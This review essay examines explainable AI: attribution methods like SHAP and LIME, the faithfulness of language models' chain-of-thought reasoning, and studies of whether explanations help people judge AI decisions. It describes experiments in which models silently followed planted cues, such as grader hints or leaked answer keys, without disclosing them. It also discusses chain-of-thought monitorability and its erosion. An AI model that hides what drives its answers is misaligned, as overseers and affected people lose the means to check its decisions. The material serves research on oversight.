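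*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single number per feature can't represent even some very simple functions if they include one or more groups of correlated features. Many features in a loan application are correlated, such as income and years of employment. As a remedy, the paper proposes giving scores to groups of features.

Günther and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by Bordt and colleagues, ask what a recipient can learn from a perfectly faithful explanation. They point out that a program could "explain" the output f(x) by repeating f(x), which would be entirely faithful but useless. They therefore propose that an explanation should also be informative. Before seeing the explanation, the recipient can narrow the model down to a set of possible functions, using what she already knows and the output she has seen. The explanation then lets her rule out the functions that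 would have produced a different explanation. It is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning less able to fit random labels.

By this standard, a gradient (the slopes of the model at x) is informative if the recipient knows that the model is linear, because only one linear function has that value and those slopes at x. If the function has tiny, steep ripples, its slopes at one point depend only on the ripples. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the function is differentiable, and that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth. Counterfactuals become informative if the function can't change too fast, and SHAP becomes informative if the tree is shallow. A developer could also attest that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of x. Without such restrictions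 or attestations, Günther and colleagues doubt that these explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

They go further and say that, for complex models, these explanations provide no tangible information about the decision function. This seems too strong for one important purpose, helping someone get a different decision. If the bank correctly tells Mr. Smith that he would have received the loan with €10,000 more income, he has learned something he can use when he next applies, even though the statement covers a single point of the function. It only helps him if everything else about him stays the same and the bank keeps the same model.

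### Testing attributions against the model

Experiments from 2026 suggest that attributions contain some information about what drives a model. A common test is to delete features and see how the prediction changes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes the two standard measures for text. Comprehensiveness measures whether the explanation includes all the words that matter. If it does, removing the top-scoring words should change the prediction a lot. Sufficiency measures whether the top-scoring words alone reproduce the prediction.

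*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports such tests on 100 inputs to a small language model. LIME and a version of SHAP did consistently better than random scores, and better than removing one word at a time. On a medical triage task, though, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, while a new variant of SHAP had the best sufficiency. These tests may also overstate how well the methods work, because LIME and SHAP themselves work by removing words and observing how the output changes.

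Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) used a wider range of tests in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models to predict California house prices and another 85 to predict red wine quality. They kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine models that were nearly as accurate as the best one for each task. They then shifted individual features and compared the change in the prediction with the SHAP and LIME attributions.

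| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature did not move the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Correlation between the ranking by attribution and the ranking by real effect (random scores: about 0) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| "Irrelevant" features that still affected the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
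| Ratio of the top two attributions did not match the ratio of their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The rankings were far better than chance, especially for houses, but the sizes of the attributions were unreliable. A bank with explanations of this quality could say with some confidence that income mattered more than the applicant's least important feature, but not that income mattered three times as much as debt. It would be even less justified in citing a score near zero as evidence that the model ignored her postcode, since more than a quarter of the features with such scores had an effect. Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't always mean the explanation was wrong, because features can interact.

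Spieker and colleagues also compared pairs of models whose explanations ranked different features highest. If the explanations were right, each model should have responded more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did. This failed in about 70% of the pairs, so the apparent differences between models often came from the explanation method. On the wine data, however, LIME ranked the same feature highest for all 27 models. They couldn't tell whether that feature mattered most in every model or whether LIME had hidden differences between them.

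Attributions for the internal parts of language models show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP values of 116 features extracted from inside a language model with the effects of intervening on each one. The correlation for the size of the effect was weak, at about 0.26 to 0.28, but unlikely to be due to chance. There was no significant correlation for the direction of the effect, which is what an applicant most needs to know if she wants to improve her chances.

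### The defence from science

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) gives the most developed reply to these criticisms. Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that general-purpose methods like SHAP can be unreliable, but he denies that this makes them worthless. A completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to understand as the model itself, so any usable explanation has to leave things out. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models by stating where the simplification stops being valid and testing what follows from it. Oh calls this bounded factivity. He adds that knowledge comes from the whole process of combining a model's behaviour, an explanation method, researchers' expertise and new measurements, and he calls this mediated understanding.

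His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreas tissue and used attributions to see which parts the models relied on. Most research on the disease focuses on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best model relied mainly on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index, that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

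This is a good argument for using explanations in science, but it gives little support to the premise that they are faithful. Klein and colleagues confirmed the finding about fat cells by measuring tissue, so it would stand even if the attribution that suggested it had misdescribed the model. The same is true of the fault in the horse classifier, which an explanation also suggested and a separate test confirmed.

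When a bank refuses a loan, there is nothing like the tissue to check the explanation against. The bank's claim is about its own model, so it can only be checked against that model, and the bank decides who may query it. Oh's defence explicitly assumes open and accessible models and sets aside questions of ethics and social responsibility. He also acknowledges that he relies mainly on one case study and has no measure of how accurate an explanation needs to be. Scientists can manage without such a measure for a while because further experiments will expose a bad hypothesis, but a loan applicant would need it as soon as she is refused, especially as the bank can choose the explanation method and reference group that suit it best.

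Oh also compares post-hoc explanations with those of human experts, who often can't say how they reached a judgement and rationalise it afterwards. People still listen to experts despite this, and a model, unlike a mind, can be inspected and tested. But Bordt and colleagues point out that people come to trust an expert's explanations over repeated dealings, in which others can test what she says and she has a reputation to lose. Most applicants deal with the bank's model only once, so they can't build up trust in this way.

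The defence applies better to the analyst with the flagged file, who can open it and check what an attribution points to, much as Klein and colleagues went back to the tissue. But if the attribution gives part of the file a score near zero, she can't tell by opening the file whether the detector ignored that part.

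## Do the reasons that language models write down match what drives their answers?

If the bank used a language model to assess applications, it could ask that model why it refused Mr. Smith instead of using a second program such as SHAP or LIME. Researchers trained the models in *Pando* to give false reasons, so those results don't show whether the reasons that ordinary language models give are faithful.

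### Before or after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore affect it. If the model gives its reasons after answering, they are a reconstruction that may be accurate but can't have affected the answer.

Developers now train many models to write a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps, before they answer. They train these reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that this kind of training has an advantage. If nobody rewards the chain of thought for how it looks, it may contain things that training discourages the model from putting in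 its answers. When someone asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, its training pushes it to make the steps look helpful and harmless, like everything else it writes.

A bank that uses a reasoning model may therefore have both a chain of thought and a reply about the same decision. The reply may contain its own reasons, which may not match those in the chain of thought.

### The cue test

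Researchers usually test written reasons by adding something to the prompt that they know can change the answer. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the option in the cue, and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges it:

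disclosure rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all switched answers)

In a lending system, the cue might be a note in the file saying that a manager expects a refusal. If the note turns an approval into a refusal and the written reasons mention only income, they omit a factor that changed the decision.

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the correct answer always came first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that the models then often chose the first option on new questions but never mentioned the order in their reasoning. When this led them to a wrong answer, they still wrote a detailed argument for it.

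Reasoning models do better than these older models, which are now of historical interest. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason this way. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported lower rates the same year in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives those rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The texts that left out the cue tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also tried further reinforcement learning, but according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the disclosure rate rose only at first and then levelled off.

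Young repeated the six-cue test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. He used 498 exam questions, some of them graduate-level science, and each cue pointed to a wrong answer. Excluding a cue that only reordered the options, the models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. This rate was almost unrelated to the number of parameters a model used, but it varied greatly with the kind of cue.

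| What the cue told the model | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to ordinary institutions, because a loan file may well contain an earlier refusal or a colleague's opinion but is unlikely to contain a stolen answer key.

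The exact rates deserve less weight than the differences between cues. For DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic reported 39%, Chua and Evans 59% and Young 74.8%. Young suggests that his rate was higher because his cues were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and his judge, another language model, counted acknowledgments more generously. He then scored the same texts with a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, and the rate rose to 94.8%. A company could honestly report very different figures for the same system, depending on how it worded the cues and scored the texts.

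### Cues that arrive through a tool

In these tests the cue was part of the question, but a system in actual use is more likely to get important information from a tool, such as a lookup of a credit file or network log. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) examined whether this makes a difference. Their cues indicated what a user would like to hear, such as a liberal or a conservative answer to a political question. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They either summarized the preference plainly or gave raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

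Gema and colleagues also applied a stricter standard than a mention, counting a chain of thought as disclosing the cue only if it recorded a decision to adapt the answer to the preference. All 15 models they tested recorded such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The share of all cued cases in which the answer followed the preference without such a record was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool.

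Asking for better reasons didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in user messages without recording it. Language models did the scoring here too. The two judges disagreed about a fair number of individual texts but found the same overall pattern. The cues were preferences rather than facts about a case, so the gap may differ for a credit file.

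Language models' written reasoning can fail to match what drives their answers even when questions are naturally worded and contain no planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave plausible arguments for answers that followed an unstated bias, and models that used clearly illogical steps to skip over gaps in a problem. Reasoning models still did this, but less than others.

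### The reply that the user sees

A refused applicant is more likely to receive the model's final reply than its chain of thought. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the cue, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". He found 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the cue suggested.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
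|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 replies. Other models, including DeepSeek-R1, usually repeated the cue in the reply.

Searching for words is a crude method because Young's list includes common ones like "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a long text will sometimes contain by accident, so the true gap may be smaller. The prompts also asked the models to choose an option but didn't ask them to explain it, so it is unsurprising that a short reply would leave out the cue. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a reply summarises the chain of thought. If the bank sends Mr. Smith only the reply, he may not see a reason that the bank could read in its own records.

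### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with inaccurate ones. As Oh did for post-hoc explanations, they point out that a readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so a text may omit the cue without misdescribing anything.

They ran the cue test on three small models and, as usual for this test, most of the texts failed (at least 80%). They then ran two other tests on the texts that had failed. The first replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for about 60% in one setting. The second altered the model itself so that it lost the content of a single reasoning step. For one of the models, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained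 a step whose removal changed the answer. So the answers often depended on the written reasoning, even when it didn't mention the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write out their reasoning repeatedly. When the cue was the professor's opinion, one model acknowledged it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time, while the other two did so less than 50% of the time. Further attempts made little difference when the cue was a data tag or a pattern of black squares.

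They are right that a missing cue doesn't prove the rest of the text false. A true but partial account can be useful to a developer who wants to understand how a model works on a problem, but it is much less useful to Mr. Smith. He receives only one letter, not the best of 16. If his income and a manager's note both contributed to the refusal, and the letter mentions only his income, every sentence in it could be true and he still wouldn't know there was a note to object to.

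### When the text has to carry the computation

The best argument for treating a chain of thought as evidence comes from how language models are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers, with information moving only from earlier layers to later ones. The results of a late layer can get back to the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers provide therefore has to pass through the written text at some point. Korbak and colleagues compare the text to working memory. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper depends on the intermediate figures in a similar way.

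From this, Korbak and colleagues derive what they call the externalised reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the readability is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text and tend to use words in their ordinary sense. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which models also show on tasks they could do without writing anything down. That propensity can help people spot problems, but a change in training could remove it.

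Several experiments support the distinction. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on general exam questions, researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity well before its written reasoning reached one. The reasoning after that point contributed little to the decision. The text followed the computation more closely on problems where the answer emerged step by step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which an added piece of information was easier to detect from the text if it shaped the intermediate steps than if it mainly affected the final answer.

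This suggests that a chain of thought is better evidence for some decisions than for others, and it may be weakest for the most routine decisions about people. A model that has to work out what a long, tangled program does will probably need to write down intermediate results, and an analyst can learn something from them. A loan application with a dozen fields is much easier, so the model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the form. The reasoning it then writes need not contain the real reason.

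Korbak and colleagues stress that even on hard tasks, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning will appear in the text, and other relevant reasoning may be missing. They also say that when thinking out loud isn't necessary, reading the text doesn't by itself provide strong evidence that a system is safe.

Later work has tried to measure how useful a chain of thought is to someone overseeing a model, which researchers call its monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a second language model rate a chain of thought for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and for coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both are easy to measure, but a text could score well on both even if the model didn't use it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes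 that developers regularly publish evidence on five conditions, one of which is that the chain of thought exists and that complex reasoning depends on it.

That condition may not last. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new architectures could let models reason for longer without writing anything. In September 2026, Fortune covered reports that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

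### Checking the text against the model's insides

Whoever runs a model can record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes, and in principle can use them to check the model's stated reasons without relying on the text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried this on three small models. They used cases in which the model chose the option that a cue pointed to but didn't mention the cue in its chain of thought. The cue caused some of these answers, and the model would have given the others anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin could tell these apart because they had also asked every question without the cue.

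They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to tell the two groups apart. For comparison, they gave the full text to another language model, GPT-5 nano, told it how the cue had been added, and asked it to judge. The probe did better than GPT-5 nano for all three models when it used activations from the end of the reasoning. It did about as well as GPT-5 nano when it used activations from before the model started reasoning. So in these cases, the model's internal state held information about the cue's influence that its written reasons didn't convey.

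The check is only partly independent, because the probe learned from examples that a cue test had already labelled. It can therefore recognise the influence of cues that someone thought to try. Mirtaheri and Belkin used multiple-choice questions and three known kinds of cue, and they leave open whether their results extend to subtler biases. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger reader might have narrowed the gap.

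In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, with causes that nobody had planted. They looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The mistake came from the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers changed these to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

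Karvonen and colleagues then asked a strong language model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It was given either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools that translate activations into words or lists of concepts. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

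A better way to find out whether a manager's note changed a decision is to remove the note and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about one or two dollars. Internal measurements would be most valuable where no clean edit is possible, but those are also the cases where their accuracy is hardest to check.

Success with one kind of evidence about a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee success with another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models reasoning about security flaws in software and found internal signals that influenced the models' behaviour. But a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even when it was given the correct answer. In a second study, on cues from an authority, a monitor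 could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

### What a self-explanation is evidence of

We can judge a self-explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do with a slightly different input, even if we don't know what happened inside the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that self-explanations helped with this for every model it evaluated. If the bank's model writes that it refused Mr. Smith because of his income, a reader should be somewhat better at guessing how it would treat him if his income were higher.

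The same paper concludes that models have access to facts about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such access and found no evidence of it. They trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two studies used different tasks, so the question remains open. If Karvonen and colleagues are right, a model's account of its own decision deserves about as much trust as the opinion of a well-informed outsider who has read the same file.

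A self-explanation is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses. If a chain of thought mentions an applicant's postcode as grounds for refusal, the bank has good reason to rerun the case without the postcode, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the source tag after seeing the heat map of the horse. The mention alone doesn't show that the postcode affected the decision, because a chain of thought can mention factors that had no effect on the answer.

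If the text doesn't mention the postcode, the bank has learned much less. In Young's test, the reasoning did not acknowledge the cue in about 30% of the cases where the cue had changed the answer, and those were mostly blunt cues placed directly in the question. To show that postcodes played no part in its refusals, the bank would have to vary the postcodes and compare the decisions.

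## Do explanations help people tell right decisions from wrong ones?

Even if an explanation is faithful, an analyst who learns that the detector flagged a file for contacting an outside server still has to decide whether that is a good reason. The second premise of the argument for explanations is that she can tell. If so, explanations should help her accept the detector's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

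### Acceptance of right and wrong outputs

Researchers often don't test this directly, and instead use measures such as how much people say they trust a system or how often they follow its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, notes that "appropriate reliance" on AI often just means taking its advice. A high score could therefore mean that people judge the advice well or that they accept all of it.

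It is more useful to compare how often people accept right outputs (a_R) with how often they accept wrong ones (a_W). A high a_W indicates overreliance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) uses "under-reliance" for the opposite fault, when people rely too little on correct suggestions. The gap a_R − a_W measures how well they tell right from wrong. If the detector is right in a proportion p of cases, and there are only two possible answers, the proportion of correct final decisions is

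p × a_R + (1 − p) × (1 − a_W)

The table applies this formula to an analyst who works without explanations, and then with two kinds of explanation. The acceptance rates are invented.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | 50 points |
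| Correct decisions if the detector is right 80% of the time | 66% | 78% | 78% |
| Correct decisions if it is right 50% of the time | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if it is right 20% of the time | 54% | 42% | 72% |

When the detector is right 80% of the time, the two kinds of explanation look equally good, but the persuasive one only makes the analyst accept more of the detector's outputs, whether they are right or wrong. That helps while most outputs are right (she would reach 80% by accepting them all), makes no difference when half are right, and does harm once an attacker can make the detector wrong most of the time. If a study reports only average accuracy, readers can't tell which kind of explanation it tested.

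### Well-explained wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam questions each. Each question came with an AI's answer and a language model's explanation of that answer. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, and the explanations for both followed the same templates. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

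| Average trust, out of 7 | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Rating based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

Participants based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so participants did notice some errors. But on hard questions, wrong answers scored 0.20 points higher than right ones.

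Fan and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge gives people some protection, but their figures only partly support this. Participants who relied on what they knew gave right answers much higher scores, but they trusted wrong answers almost as much as everyone else did (4.47 against 4.53). Participants also reported the basis of each rating themselves, and someone who recognises a correct answer will naturally credit her own knowledge. So the comparison doesn't show that people would catch more errors if a bank or a hospital told them to rely on their own judgement.

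The style of the explanation also mattered. Wrong answers were most persuasive relative to right ones when the explanation cited sources and statistics or used equations, usually in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. Official letters and technical reports normally use the more persuasive style, so readers can't treat it as a warning sign.

The experiment is limited because participants reported their own trust and didn't have to act on it. Every answer also came with an explanation, so the results can't show whether people would have done better or worse with the answer alone.

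### Explanations compared with predictions alone

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need a group that sees the AI's prediction without one. Otherwise, they may credit the explanation with a gain that came from the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included such a group and found that seeing a prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation had no significant further effect.

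*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations in cases where they might help more. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of such experiments, people and the AI were about equally good at the tasks, which were classifying text and answering questions, so each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes. Explanations didn't improve the joint results. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

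Language models write more fluent explanations than older methods, but they don't seem to have solved this problem. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

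The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance and expected the persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. An unplanned analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations might have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

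In the most recent meta-analysis of such experiments, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. He measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 would be a gain of one percentage point.

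| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The average benefit of adding an explanation is therefore small, and may be close to zero in well-run studies. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Results varied considerably, and a few unusual studies accounted for much of the variation.

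Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so the small benefit might come from people accepting more advice, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or between 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points depending on how the AI presented its advice. But their effect on how often people followed the advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain gives no reason to think that participants had become better at spotting errors.

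These results are in tension with the lesson from DARPA's programme that explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong. That may be true of some of the programme's systems, but it isn't safe to assume it of explanations in general.

### Law students, physicians and inspectors

Most of these experiments tested laypeople, and experts might do better. The bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani is an early test of this, although its experts were law students. They saw either the classifier's real rules or one of three imitations, and decided whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

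| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The real rules, which used race and gender | 9.1% |
| An imitation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| An imitation with none of these | 70% |
| An imitation with relevant criminal history only | 88% |

Only 41 students took part, in groups of about ten, so one person's answer could change a group's percentage by about ten points. Still, the pattern is clear. The students recognised race and gender as bad reasons whenever they saw them, but misjudged the model when an unfaithful explanation left these out, despite a warning that the rules showed only correlations. Six other students could ask for different views of the same model, including how it treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

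In a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs a competition for projects with a social purpose, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 real proposals on health equity (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 2024). Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some also saw its written reasons. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the researchers most recently concluded that recommendations alone improved decisions, while adding reasons made people follow the AI more often without improving their decisions.

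The reasons were especially effective at getting people to reject proposals, including some that an independent panel of experts thought should advance. Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements, since the panel's view is less objective than a diagnosis can be. Even so, the result is worrying for someone like Mr. Smith, because a loan officer reviewing the bank's automated refusals could be less likely to overturn a wrong one if it came with a well-written reason.

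The best recent comparison of laypeople and experts is a skin disease study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. The laypeople had to decide whether a mole was cancerous. The physicians had the harder task of working out which diseases a picture might show, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

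DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a language model's explanation improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone (it is unclear whether these figures are percentages or percentage points). So explanations made laypeople follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and often made them more confident in wrong answers.

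Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference between these gains wasn't statistically significant. Explanations did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion. The two groups had different tasks, so the physicians' training may not fully explain why they were harder to mislead.

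Expertise can also make explanations very useful. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave domain experts either an AI's predictions alone or predictions with heat maps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps. This is far better than Haag's average would suggest, probably because an inspector can look at a highlighted spot on a product and decide for herself whether there is a fault.

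### When checking is easier than deciding

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and that they overrely on the AI when checking its explanation would take about as much effort as doing the task themselves. The researchers tested this with mazes. Finding a way through a large maze is hard, but if the AI marks its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. These easily checked explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes.

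*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people do better than they or the AI could alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations don't allow this, because they describe what influenced the model and leave the person to solve the original problem.

Suppose the analyst believes that the detector is wrong about 1% of the files it flags, and that acting on a wrong flag would waste ten hours. Accepting a flag without checking then wastes six minutes on average, so it makes sense to spend two minutes checking an explanation, but not half an hour. In an adversarial setting, an attacker can make errors more common without her knowing, so her 1% estimate may be out of date. She would then check too little, even if her reasoning from that estimate was sound.

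This account also fits the results of Fan and colleagues. On easy questions, people could check the answer themselves, and they scored wrong answers much lower. On hard questions, they would have had to look up the cited statistics or already know the subject, so the explanation saved them little work.

Some high-stakes tasks meet the condition. When an explanation points the analyst to the routine that deletes backups, the analyst can examine that part of the file much more quickly than the whole file. A radiologist can examine the area that a heat map marks on a scan, and she has the training to judge what she finds there, which a patient might not.

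The condition usually fails when the same systems find nothing wrong. No single part of a file proves that the rest is harmless, and a healthy patch of lung doesn't rule out disease elsewhere, so the expert would have to repeat most of the work to check the answer. This matters a great deal for malware detection because attackers want the detector to pass malicious files. Researchers have run few experiments with security analysts, so it is still uncertain how often explanations save them work.

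Decisions about loans, bail and jobs fail the condition for a different reason. They depend on predictions that no one can check yet. If the bank's model refuses Mr. Smith because of his low income, a loan officer can quickly confirm his income, but this doesn't tell her whether he would have repaid the loan. Checking the facts in an explanation can catch a clerical error, such as the wrong debt ratio in Aisha's file, but it can't show that the model drew the right conclusion from correct facts.

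People might learn over time which reasons tend to accompany errors, provided they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines 74 earlier experiments and finds that explanations tended to go with better teamwork between people and AI when participants also received feedback, though only ten of the studies provided it. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision and still found no benefit from explanations. Lenders' feedback is also incomplete, because they learn which borrowers default but never whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

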